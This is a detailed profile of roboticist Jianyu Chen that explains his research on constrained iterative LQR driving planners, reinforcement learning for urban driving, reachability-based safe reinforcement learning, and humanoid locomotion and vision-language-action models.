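# Jianyu Chen: from control research at Berkeley to Tsinghua and humanoid robots

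## Education at Tsinghua and Berkeley and research on self-driving cars

Jianyu Chen (陈建宇, born 1992) is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) in Beijing and the founder of Robot Era, which builds humanoid robots. On his homepage, he lists his interests as embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), robotics, reinforcement learning and control. He worked mainly on self-driving cars during his doctorate at Berkeley, before moving to humanoids.

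Control is the engineering of rules that choose a machine's inputs, such as steering or motor torque, so that it behaves as wanted. A thermostat is a simple example. In machine learning, such a rule is called a policy. It maps what a robot or car senses to what it does, and is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trying actions, scoring each one with a number called a reward, and shifting towards actions that earn a high total. Most self-driving systems of the 2010s used separate modules for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained model to go from sensor input to action.

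### Training

According to his CV, Chen studied for a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Tsinghua from 2011 to 2015, with a second major in economics from 2012. Press profiles name a different department. KrASIA's *More than a hardware play*, a 2025 interview, reports that he entered the Department of Precision Instruments in 2011 and describes that department as a pioneer of two-legged humanoid research in China. Liu (刘, 2026) writes in *北京百亿具身独角兽，又融资10亿* that he graduated from it. But his author's note in Chen, Zhan and Tomizuka (2019), *Autonomous Driving Motion Planning With Constrained Iterative LQR*, names the Department of Mechanical Engineering. He may have entered one department and finished in the other, but Liu's version would still be wrong. The author's note is closest to the event and probably deserves the most weight.

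From 2015 to 2020 he did his PhD in control at the University of California, Berkeley, under Masayoshi Tomizuka. Tomizuka was born in Tokyo in 1946 and joined Berkeley in 1974, straight after finishing his doctorate at MIT, according to AACC's *Masayoshi Tomizuka*. His Mechanical Systems Control lab applies control theory to physical machines. CITRIS's *Masayoshi Tomizuka* lists optimal, preview, adaptive and robust control among the lab's methods, and robot arms among the machines. Zhao, a student there until 2018, worked on suppressing vibration in industrial robots, while Tang led the lab's research on behaviour in autonomous driving. More than 100 of Tomizuka's academic "descendants" and colleagues gathered in August 2026 for his 80th birthday, according to Xu Chen's *Tomizuka Fest 2026* (2026).

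Jianyu Chen also spent three summers in industry. In June and July 2017, he was a visiting student at Denso International America, part of the Japanese car-parts maker Denso, which supported one of the driving studies described below. He was then a research intern at two self-driving companies, nuTonomy (May to August 2018) and Waymo (June to September 2019).

His CV does not name his dissertation. The closest statement of its argument is the biographical note in Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives his aim as robots that learn "safe, interpretable and scalable perceptual-control policies". This aim fit the lab's work. The subtitle of a labmate's thesis, Sun (2019), *Intelligent and High-Performance Behavior Design of Autonomous Systems*, includes the phrase "Learning, Optimization and Control",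 and Chen's own first papers used optimisation.

### Planning a path by optimisation

Motion planning means choosing where the car will be, and when, over the next several seconds. In the 2019 planning paper, Chen and colleagues plan eight seconds ahead in 40 steps of 0.2 seconds. Four numbers describe the car at each step: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The planner chooses an acceleration and a steering angle.

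A bicycle model links each step to the next. It treats each pair of wheels as one, so a car with wheelbase L and steering angle δ follows an arc of curvature κ = tan δ / L. In a step of length T, at initial speed v and acceleration a, the car covers a distance l = vT + ½aT². Its speed changes by aT and its heading by κl. At a steady 8 m/s, the car travels 1.6 metres per step. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and the wheels turned 6 degrees, its heading changes by a little over 3 degrees per step.

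Each trajectory has a cost, which is the sum of penalties over all its steps. The penalties for hard acceleration and sharp steering grow with the square of their size. Any gap between the car's speed and the desired speed also adds a penalty, as does any distance from a reference line such as the middle of the lane. Chen and colleagues measure that distance to the whole line. A common method ties each step to its own reference point, but on a bend with a stop line ahead, those points pull a braking car off the centreline.

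If the car's motion were linear and the cost quadratic, the best inputs would follow from a formula, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). A turning car is not linear. Iterative LQR gets around this by solving an approximate problem over and over:

1. Start from some workable trajectory, for example one that holds a constant speed.
2. Work backwards from the last step. Write Vₖ(x) for the least cost still to pay from state x at step k. It obeys the Bellman equation, Vₖ(x) = minᵤ [Lₖ(x, u) + Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u))], where L is the cost of one step, u the input and f the car model. The algorithm replaces the bracket with a quadratic approximation around the current trajectory. The minimum of a quadratic has a formula, and it yields a change of input qₖ + Qₖδx: a fixed nudge, plus a correction proportional to how far the state has strayed from the trajectory.
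3. Simulate the car forwards with the new inputs. The result becomes the current trajectory, and the cycle repeats until it settles.

This is fast, but it doesn't handle constraints such as a car's braking and steering limits or the obstacles it must avoid. An early version, Chen, Zhan and Tomizuka's 2017 *Constrained Iterative LQR for On-Road Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, added a penalty that rose exponentially near an obstacle. The penalty was finite, so a trajectory through an obstacle could still be chosen if it did well enough on other terms. The 2019 paper uses a logarithmic barrier, b = −(1/t) log(−g), where g is a quantity that must stay below zero and t is a positive number that sets how sharp the barrier is.

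For an obstacle, −g is the clearance. With t = 1 and distances in metres, the barrier cost is −ln 5, about −1.6, at a clearance of 5 metres and −ln 0.1, about 2.3, at 10 centimetres. It grows without limit as the clearance goes to zero. Negative values are not a problem, since only differences between trajectories matter. Moving one centimetre closer adds 0.002 to the cost at the larger distance and about 0.1 at the smaller, fifty times as much. With t = 10 all these values are ten times smaller, so the barrier matters only very near the obstacle.

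The full algorithm therefore runs two loops. The inner loop is iterative LQR with the barriers added to the cost. The outer loop raises t by a fixed factor and solves again, so that the barrier approaches a vertical wall. An update can still jump over the wall, so the algorithm checks each new trajectory and shortens the step until the trajectory satisfies every constraint.

Chen and colleagues prove that this process converges to a local optimum of the original problem. Each barrier solution meets all but one of the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. The exception is a product that should equal 0 but equals −1/t, an error that vanishes as t grows. Because the optimum is only local, whoever supplies the starting trajectory also chooses the side on which to pass an obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that every starting trajectory that goes to the left ends as the best left-hand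 pass.

They tested the planner on simulated roads with parked cars, a crowded lane change and an overtaking manoeuvre on a two-way road. In the overtaking test, the car starts at 10 m/s behind one doing 3 m/s. The planner accelerates and overtakes before the oncoming car arrives if that car is doing 9 m/s, but brakes and lets it go by first if it is doing 15 m/s. Average computing time ranged from 0.14 to 0.22 seconds in Matlab on a laptop, and the upper end is slightly too slow to replan at every 0.2-second step. The planner was much faster than a standard general-purpose solver on the parked-car case, though some of the gain came from giving the algorithm exact derivatives.

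In *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving With Extended Constrained Iterative LQR*, a follow-up that Chen co-wrote, Shimizu, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out that the method's logarithm causes numerical trouble when the starting trajectory already breaks a constraint. *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, criticizes earlier work for making simple assumptions about how other vehicles will move and for requiring engineers to retune the cost weights by hand for each kind of scenario. Changxi You (2022), in *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator*, tested a version of the method outside simulation on a level-3 driving platform, which is built to drive itself under some conditions with a person ready to take over.

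### The turn to learning

Chen himself took up the problem of hand-tuning. He was also motivated by the goal of building a general-purpose intelligent robot, which KrASIA traces to his encounter with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go with the help of reinforcement learning. The planning paper had expressed reservations about learned drivers because it is hard to give them theoretical guarantees of long-term safety. Chen was already training such drivers by the time the paper appeared in print.

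In *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) address the expense of designing a driving policy by hand and maintaining it as the number of situations grows. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns from data to reproduce what an expert driver did. Since nothing guarantees that a network's output is safe, they paired it with a separate safety controller. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where the car had to find its way through a complex virtual city.

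A month later, the same three researchers argued against imitation in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*. They wrote that expert data is costly. Experts also seldom demonstrate a near-crash, so a program that imitates them never learns to escape one, and it cannot drive better than they do. Reinforcement learning has none of these limits in principle. "Model-free" means that the program learns which actions bring good results without first learning to predict how the traffic will move.

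Earlier attempts using raw camera images had failed, so Chen and his colleagues simplified the input. Their software draws a bird's-eye picture of a 40-metre square around the car, with the drivable road in grey, the route in blue, other road users as green boxes and the car itself as a red one. Past positions appear as dimmer boxes. A second network, trained beforehand on 50,000 such pictures, compresses each picture into 64 numbers, which the policy uses to set acceleration and steering. This is not end-to-end driving by the definition above, because a perception module has to supply the boxes.

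The reward at each step equals the car's speed, up to a limit of 5 m/s, with a penalty for going faster. The reward drops slightly for sharp steering, by 1 for straying more than 2 metres from the route, and by 10 for a collision. A constant penalty of 0.1 discourages standing still.

The task was to enter a roundabout in CARLA, pass two exits, leave at the third and reach a goal point. There were 100 other vehicles in the town, nearly half of them near the roundabout. Chen and colleagues compared three algorithms. Double deep Q-network (DDQN) estimates the long-run reward of each action on a fixed list and usually picks the best. TD3 outputs continuous commands and guards against over-optimism by taking the lower of two value estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also outputs continuous commands, and it earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which makes it explore more. The baseline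 was an older algorithm, DDPG, working from front-camera images. Even on an empty roundabout it learned only to turn right and leave the lane, so they dropped it from the test with traffic. Each of the others then had 50 attempts in traffic, and the table gives the share that got as far as each checkpoint:

| Algorithm | Entrance | First exit | Second exit | Desired exit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
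| SAC | 86% | 80% | 74% | 64% | 58% |
| TD3 | 88% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DDQN | 80% | 52% | 38% | 8% | 0% |

SAC succeeded in 29 of 50 trials (58%), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-40s to about 70%. This was a real advance on a baseline that learned nothing, but nowhere near good enough for a road. Almost all the failures were rear-end collisions, and the paper's explanation is convincing. The picture shows speed only through the fading of past boxes, and compressing the picture into 64 numbers often removes that fading, so the policy had little information about how fast other cars were going.

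### What "interpretable" means

In a 2020 paper, published in a journal in 2021, Chen, Tomizuka and Shengbo Eben Li of Tsinghua removed the perception module. Li later became a regular co-author. Their system instead takes a front-camera image and a lidar image, made by projecting laser range measurements onto the ground and drawing in the planned route. Both images are only 64 by 64 pixels.

The system uses these to build a latent state, a compact internal summary of the situation, and updates it with each new observation. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Others decode the latent state back into the two sensor images and into a bird's-eye "mask" much like the picture in the earlier work, showing the lanes, the route, nearby vehicles and the car itself. The policy's only input is the latent state.

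All of these parts are trained together with one objective. It rewards accurate reconstruction of the images and the mask, penalises latent states that depart from the network's prediction, and adds the expected driving reward with SAC's bonus for varied actions. The simulator supplies correct masks during training, but afterwards the system must produce them from camera and lidar data alone.

The car started at random places in a CARLA town with about 6 kilometres of road and 100 other vehicles. The baselines were DQN (the simpler ancestor of DDQN), DDPG, TD3 and SAC, all with the same image encoders and a memory for past frames. According to Chen and colleagues, these "almost do not work at all", and the latent method clearly beat them. The paper reports curves of average reward over five training runs but no success or collision rate, so the results can't be compared directly with the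 58% from the roundabout.

"Interpretable" refers to the mask, in which a person can see which vehicles and lanes the latent state contains. Over 10,000 frames, the decoded masks differed from the true ones by 0.032 on average, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The paper calls this high accuracy, but the error can stay low even when a car is missing. If the mask covers the same 40-metre square as before, a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide fills about 0.6% of it, so leaving that car out would add at most 0.006 to the error for the frame.

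The masks are more persuasive as explanations when the car crashes. In one collision at an intersection, the decoded mask omitted the other vehicle. In another collision, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the mask showed it entirely in its own, probably because nearly all the training traffic kept to its lanes. Engineers can act on such diagnoses. But even a mask that placed every vehicle correctly would not explain why the policy chose to brake or to go. The authors acknowledge that the method shows how the system represents its surroundings but not how it decides.

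### The same roundabout, planned and learned

Merging into a crowded roundabout illustrates the difference between the two approaches. The 2019 planner was never tested in one, so there is no score to compare with SAC's, but much of the difference is clear from how each method is structured.

The planner takes as input the predicted position of every other car at each of its 40 steps. If those predictions are right and the starting trajectory is free of collisions, the planner returns a trajectory that avoids collisions and stays within the car's limits, and an engineer can verify this before the car moves. The predictions are harder to get right in dense traffic, because drivers in a roundabout slow down or close the gap in response to the car trying to enter, while the planner treats their paths as fixed. The planner also finds only a local optimum, so its plan can depend on the starting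 trajectory. If that trajectory keeps the car still, the result may be a plan to wait, and if it enters ahead of the next car, a plan to go. Some other part of the system therefore has to decide whether to wait or go, which is arguably the hard decision.

The SAC policy doesn't need a forecast or a starting guess. It learned when to yield by practising against simulated traffic, and it got into the roundabout in 86% of attempts. But it has no guarantees, even in situations that resemble its training, because its reward gives collisions a finite penalty that enough progress can outweigh. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car can earn back in two steps at the speed limit (leaving aside the future reward that a crash might forfeit). The 2020 paper raised the penalty to 200, which takes 25 steps to earn back at its limit of 8 m/s. The planner's barrier doesn't allow this trade-off, because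 its penalty is infinite at contact.

These results date from 2019 and 2020, and the industry has since become interested in end-to-end driving. In 2025, KrASIA's interviewer told Jianyu Chen that many carmakers were looking at such architectures. NVIDIA's *Yuxiao Chen* page lists a December 2025 survey of closed-loop training, in which a driving model learns from the consequences of its own actions as well as from recorded human driving.

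## Return to Tsinghua and research on safe reinforcement learning

Chen became an assistant professor at IIIS in November 2020, two months after leaving Berkeley. Liu (刘) reports that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, recruited him, though neither Chen's CV nor his institute profile mentions Yao. At IIIS, Chen runs the Intelligent Systems and Robotics Laboratory. He describes its aim as robots with "high performance and high intelligence".

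Chen wrote many of his first papers there with Shengbo Eben Li, the co-author of his 2020 driving paper. Li works on automated vehicles, optimal control and reinforcement learning at Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility, and became a full professor in 2020. Tsinghua University lists him as a visiting scholar at Berkeley in 2015, the year Chen started there, but there is no account of how they met on either man's page. The first author of their earliest joint paper on Chen's CV, from 2018, was L. Xin, who also wrote a paper with Chen and Tomizuka that year and may have connected Chen and Li. Li co-wrote 15 of the 21 papers on the CV from 2021 and 2022, and six of those 15 are about reinforcement learning under constraints.

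### Three meanings of "safe"

The simplest way to make a learned policy safer is to subtract a penalty from its reward when something goes wrong. Chen's policy for driving through roundabouts learned this way, so the reward it got for making progress could offset the penalty for a collision.

Another approach, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), counts violations as a cost separate from the reward. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. If a crash costs 1 and ends the drive, a limit of 0.01 accepts about one crash in a hundred drives (ignoring discounting, which gives later costs less weight). A limit of zero accepts no crashes, but in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that one standard algorithm then earned almost no reward.

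A state constraint is stricter because it must hold at every moment, as when a car has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Constraining the average distance would not be enough, since a car that keeps a large distance for an hour can still crash. Engineers write the constraint using a function h of the state, and a state s is acceptable if h(s) ≤ 0. Three of Chen's papers with Li use a softer version, the chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation.

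### The feasible set

A car may satisfy its constraint now and still be unable to satisfy it a moment later. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and cannot steer needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. If the obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit it yet but will do so at about 9 m/s, even under full braking.

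The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can keep the constraint satisfied forever. For this car, travelling at speed v, those are the states where the gap to the obstacle is at least v²/16. Each policy also has its own feasible set, which may be smaller. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so the state with a 30-metre gap is outside that driver's set, even though harder braking could stop the car in time.

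### Reachability as a constraint

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Dongjie Yu, Haitong Ma, Li and Chen, train a policy to earn reward without leaving the feasible set. They call the method RCRL. It rests on a safety value V(s), the largest value of h that the policy will ever encounter starting from s. If even the worst moment ahead has h ≤ 0, every moment does. The safety value obeys a simple recursion,

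V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. The worst from now on is either the present moment or the worst of what follows.

For the braking car, let h be minus the gap in metres. Under full braking the gap changes as follows, with a negative number meaning that the car has run into the obstacle:

| Time (s) | Gap from a 30 m start | Gap from a 20 m start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
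| 0.5 | 21 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 9 | −1 |
| 2.0 | 6 | −4 |
| 2.5 | 5 | −5 |

Applying the recursion from the bottom row upwards gives a V of −5 in every row of the 30-metre case, so the car is safe throughout. In the 20-metre case V is +5 in every row, so it indicates the crash even at time zero, when h is still −20, well within the constraint.

Earlier reachability methods looked for the policy with the lowest possible V. This is the safest policy, but a car following it brakes hard at every opportunity and makes no progress. Yu and colleagues instead calculate V for the policy they are training and require V ≤ 0 wherever that is achievable. From the 30-metre start, the car can continue at full speed for another quarter of a second before it has to brake. For starting states outside the feasible set, they ignore reward and train the policy only to make the worst violation as small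 as possible.

The recursion can't be used for training as it stands, because it has too many solutions. For a car parked 5 metres from an obstacle, s′ is the same as s, so the equation reads V = max{−5, V}, and any number from −5 upwards fits. Yu and colleagues therefore train on a discounted version,

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)},

with γ = 0.99. For the parked car only −5 now fits, and repeated updates converge on a single answer. The price is a bias towards optimism, since the right-hand side can never exceed the undiscounted maximum. Suppose the braking car starts 24.9 metres away. It overshoots by 10 centimetres, so the true value is +0.1, but in half-second steps the discounted value is about −0.45, which marks the state as safe. The bias shrinks as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) takes up the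 general problem: standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while reachability depends on whether something ever happens.

RCRL then balances reward against safety with a Lagrange multiplier λ(s), which acts as a penalty weight on danger. The policy is trained to lower −R(s) + λ(s)V(s), where R(s) is the expected reward, while a second network adjusts λ to raise it. Where V is positive, λ rises, and where V is negative, it falls towards zero. RCRL has a separate multiplier for each state, whereas an ordinary CMDP method has one for the whole problem, so the feasible set doesn't have to be known in advance. In a state where a crash is unavoidable, V stays positive and λ climbs to a preset cap, until safety outweighs reward there.

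Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one policy that satisfies every achievable constraint, and smooth functions. It also assumes that the value estimates update much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the multiplier. If the starting states cover the whole feasible set, any policy that meets the constraints also has the largest feasible set possible. The experiments don't meet these conditions. Their states are continuous, the smoothness of the networks is unknown, and training stops after a finite number of steps, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but its guarantees don't extend to the trained networks.

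### What the tests found

The first test used a point that moved along a line with acceleration limited to 0.5 and had to keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5. This problem is similar to the braking car and simple enough for a numerical solver to compute the true feasible set. The learned set closely matched the true one.

A simulated two-dimensional drone then had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1, while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5. The circle runs outside that band at the top and bottom, so following it perfectly means breaking the constraint. Yu and colleagues compared five methods, all built on SAC and each trained five times:

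| Method | Result on the drone task |
|---|---|
| RCRL | No violations, accurate tracking inside the band |
| Control barrier function | No violations, but mostly flew horizontally |
| Safety index | Flew above the upper limit, then moved horizontally |
| Limit on expected cost | Higher reward, with violations |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | Higher reward, with violations |

The result favours RCRL, but the test was modest. It used four starting positions, and in each the drone began at rest and would have stayed safe by hovering. The barrier function and the safety index also depended on hand-chosen parameters, and better choices might have narrowed the gap with RCRL.

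The last tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards or pillars. The robot no longer received the exact state, only readings from simulated lidar and other sensors. These readings consisted of 76 numbers at each step, or 112 for a four-legged robot. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its reward was similar to or better than that of the other constrained methods.

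### Safety certificates

The barrier function and safety index in that comparison belong to an older family of methods. These methods assign each state an "energy", low for safe states and high for dangerous ones, and require the controller to keep it low or bring it down. Such a function is a safety certificate if some available action can always meet the requirement.

Finding a suitable energy function is hard, and for most robots nobody knows the right formula. For the braking car, minus the gap doesn't work, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only later. Adding the speed helps. Suppose the energy is kv − d, where d is the gap, and a state counts as safe when the energy is zero or less. Full braking lowers kv by 8k per second, while the shrinking gap raises the energy by v per second. To guarantee that the energy doesn't rise at any speed up to 20 m/s, k must be at least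 2.5. But then the certificate requires a gap of 50 metres at 20 m/s, twice what the car needs to stop. Using the square root of the gap instead, with k = ¼, reduces the required gap to exactly 25 metres.

In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) tuned the formula automatically. Their energy has three adjustable parameters, including the exponent on the distance and the weight on the speed. While the policy learns to keep the energy down, a slower outer loop changes the parameters to make rises in energy rarer. In tests on six Safety Gym environments, only their method learned a policy with no violations in every one, though it earned somewhat less reward on the tasks that involved reaching a goal. A certificate with hand-picked parameters failed in the environments with larger obstacles. The paper was a finalist for the best paper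 award at the 2022 L4DC conference.

Checking the certificate itself is harder, because a valid one requires a safe action in every state. Ma and colleagues sampled states and found very little overlap between those the robot visited and those with no suitable action. This is good evidence that the controller works, but not a guarantee. The learned safe region was also smaller than the one a numerical reachability solver found, partly because three parameters can't describe every shape.

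A neural network can describe many more shapes. Yang, Jiang, Li, Chen and colleagues used one in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023). They trained it on the policy's experience, without a model of the robot or its surroundings, and checked the energy condition over several steps at a time instead of one. They report near-zero violations on classic control problems, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving.

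An energy certificate thus gives a sufficient condition for safety. A state that fails the test may still be safe, like the car with a 30-metre gap under the 50-metre rule. The reachability value is meant to place the boundary exactly where safety ends, which gives the robot more room to move but less margin if the boundary is wrong.

### Objections and later work

Learned boundaries are always slightly wrong, and RCRL drives the policy right up to them. The same group addressed this within months in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). The network predicts a range of possible safety values instead of a single number, and the policy must keep a high percentile of that range below zero. A backup "shield" policy, trained only for safety, takes over when the main policy's action looks dangerous. The method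 adds a margin where the estimated uncertainty is high, but it can't help where the predictions are wrong and the estimated uncertainty is low.

The shield also addresses a more practical complaint, that the robot learns about danger by encountering it. RCRL breaks its constraints more often early in training because it explores the boundary. The shielded version reduced these violations significantly but did not eliminate them, and the researchers left tests on real robots to future work. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, achieved zero violations during training on tasks where earlier methods needed hundreds. But those tasks had only two to four state variables, and the guarantee depends on the learned model's error estimates being sound. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead uses existing data,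 training a safety value on a large collection of extreme driving.

RCRL's theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of roads or robots. If a car's brakes fail once in a million uses, strictly speaking no state that relies on braking is feasible. Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with the probability that the policy will ever violate the constraint. They also object to using the maximum violation as a training signal. Suppose a robot cuts 10 centimetres into one hazard zone and 5 centimetres into two others. If it learns to avoid the two smaller intrusions, the maximum is still 10 centimetres, so the safety value at the start doesn't improve. A policy that minimises the maximum may also stay outside the feasible set when it could return. Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the violations when the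 policy is outside that set.

In their test on PointButton, a Safety Gym task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than their method but had over three times the violations. RCRL was not designed for random environments like these, but its violations remained high even when they gave it their probability estimate and kept only the maximum, so randomness was probably not the whole problem. I expect the maximum to suit a single fatal crash better than a series of minor intrusions, where the total matters.

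*Safe Score Matching* (2026) applies RCRL's formulation to diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in steps.

All of these methods also need someone to write down h, which is easy for a distance or a height but hard for "don't spill the coffee". *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces h with a classifier that learns to recognise failures from camera images. It then does the reachability calculation inside a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running, and treats sufficiently similar situations as failures. People still have to supply the examples and decide how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. The world model's predictions can also be wrong, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent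 Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with failures that may be missing from its limited training data.

Even a perfect h would cover only part of what people mean by AI safety. This research deals with physical constraints, a narrower problem than alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. A robot could keep every required distance while carrying out a harmful task, and its safety value would not reflect the harm.

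## Research on humanoid robots, from walking to world models

The controllers in Chen's safety papers were tested mostly in simulation. His humanoid research, which began with walking, required transferring a controller from simulation to a real robot.

### Walking without seeing the ground

A policy that learns to walk by trial and error falls many times, so researchers usually train it in simulation. The real robot differs from the simulated one because its motors may be weaker or stronger, its sensors may drift, and the floor may be icy. In *Advancing Humanoid Locomotion*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat all these differences as noise that a network can learn to remove. They call the method Denoising World Model Learning (DWL). The paper was a finalist for the best paper award at the conference RSS 2024.

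At each moment the simulator supplies 184 numbers, including the friction, the robot's speed, the forces pushing it and a 96-point height map of the ground. The real robot has only 47 of them: joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, its last action, the commanded velocity and a clock signal. During training, DWL hides the other 137 and corrupts the sensor readings, for example by shifting joint angles by up to 0.3 radians. It also varies the simulated world, with friction between 0.2 and 2 and up to 20 kilograms of extra load.

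An encoder with a memory compresses the history of noisy readings into a latent state z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the full state from z. The loss is

L = ‖s̃ − s‖₂ + λ‖z‖₁,

where s is the true state and s̃ the reconstruction. The second term pushes the entries of z towards zero, so that z keeps only what the reconstruction needs most. The policy receives z and learns by reinforcement learning at the same time, while a second network, which sees the true state, estimates how much reward will follow. On the real robot, the policy sets target positions for 12 leg joints 100 times a second, with no further training.

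Gu and colleagues compared DWL with two reduced versions on a robot 1.2 metres tall. One dropped the reconstruction loss, and the other left the ankles passive. The table gives success rates on the real robot:

| Terrain | No reconstruction | Passive ankles | Full DWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, gradient 0.25 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Up stairs, 10 cm steps | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Down stairs, 10 cm steps | 60% | 100% | 100% |
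| Irregular ground, up to 10 cm | 20% | 40% | 100% |

The robot evidently needed both the reconstruction and the active ankles to climb stairs. Every success rate is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five attempts per terrain, and a robot with a true success rate of 60% would have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. Even so, the differences on stairs and irregular ground are large enough to take seriously. Using the same network, the robot also walked outdoors on brick, soil and snow. It carried 20 kilograms, more than half its own weight.

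The robot had no camera or lidar. It inferred the rough shape of the ground from how its own body moved, so it could adapt to a staircase only after stepping on it. The "world model" here reconstructs the current state, unlike the models in Chen's later work, which predict future states.

The paper calls this the world's first humanoid to master challenging real terrain using end-to-end reinforcement learning and no retraining on the robot. Others soon went further. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues kept the reconstruction but trained it separately from the policy, and their robot hiked 3.2 kilometres over ice and snow without help. *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) combines denoising with perception of the terrain ahead. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained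 Terrain* (2026), which cites DWL, also uses vision.

### Three ways to pour a glass of water

A walking policy follows a commanded speed and direction, so another system has to determine where the robot goes and what it does there. In a speech at the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Chen divided attempts to build such a system into three stages. The stages are easiest to tell apart on a single task, such as pouring a glass of water.

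A language model used as a planner writes out steps: pick up the jug, hold it over the glass, tilt it, put it down. Separate control modules carry them out. The planner doesn't compute joint angles, so the robot can't pour unless someone has built a pouring module.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does not need such modules. It learns from demonstrations to turn the camera images and the instruction into the arm's next movements, and it does not have to represent where the water will be a second from now.

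A world-action model predicts both the coming images, such as those of water rising in a glass, and the movements that produce them. A plain world model predicts only the result of a given movement, so another program has to propose the movement.

### A planner that notices when things go wrong

A plan can fail halfway through a step, as when a robot drops a box on its way to a table. If the planner checks only on arrival, the robot will walk the rest of the way empty-handed. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes constraints along with each step, such as "robot holds box". A vision-language model checks every 0.2 seconds whether each constraint holds. If one doesn't, the robot stops the step and the language model plans again. These constraints resemble the state constraints in Chen's safety work, but they are written in words, and the system reacts only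 after a violation.

In simulation, a humanoid carried a box that it had a 4% chance of dropping each second. With DoReMi, it delivered the box in 94% of trials. The rate was 42% with SayCan, an earlier planner that doesn't check whether steps succeed, and 46% with Inner Monologue, which checks at the end of each step. On a real humanoid, DoReMi at first succeeded in 20% of trials on each of two tasks, collecting food and stacking blocks. After Guo and colleagues tuned the vision-language model on 128 image-text pairs, success rose to 90% and 80%. The real-robot test didn't include Inner Monologue with the tuned model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking during the step.

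Chen told KrASIA that his team wrote the world's first paper on integrating large language models with humanoid robots. DoReMi went online in July 2023, early enough for the claim to be possible, but it doesn't list being first among its contributions. The claim is also so broad that an earlier paper on a humanoid that merely chats through a language model would disprove it. A claim limited to planning physical tasks would be easier to defend, though the date alone doesn't establish that either.

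### A slow model and a fast one

Chen's team then turned to VLAs and, by his account, was among the first in China to replicate RT-2, Google's 2023 model. Such models have billions of parameters and respond slowly. *HiRT* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2024) divides the work between two models. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model occasionally processes the scene and the instruction and stores a summary of both. A much smaller policy uses the latest summary and the latest camera images to control the arm. Because the summary is often out of date, training pairs current images with summaries of older ones.

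This raised the control rate from 4.1 to 9.8 actions per second. When the target object moved at 1 centimetre per second, success rose to 75%, from 48% with the team's own version of RT-2. With still objects on the real arm, success did not improve (70%, against 71.3%), so the benefit comes from reacting sooner. In one ablation, refreshing the summary only every sixth step raised the rate to 13.4 actions per second but cut success on familiar tasks from 94% to 63%.

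### Predicting the future and acting on it

Image generators and many robot policies both use diffusion, so Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction with Action*, trained one network to generate both images and actions. It starts with noise and, over 75 steps, refines it into the next three images and the next three actions together. The robot carries out the first action, and the process repeats. The network can ignore missing inputs, so it can also learn from video without recorded actions.

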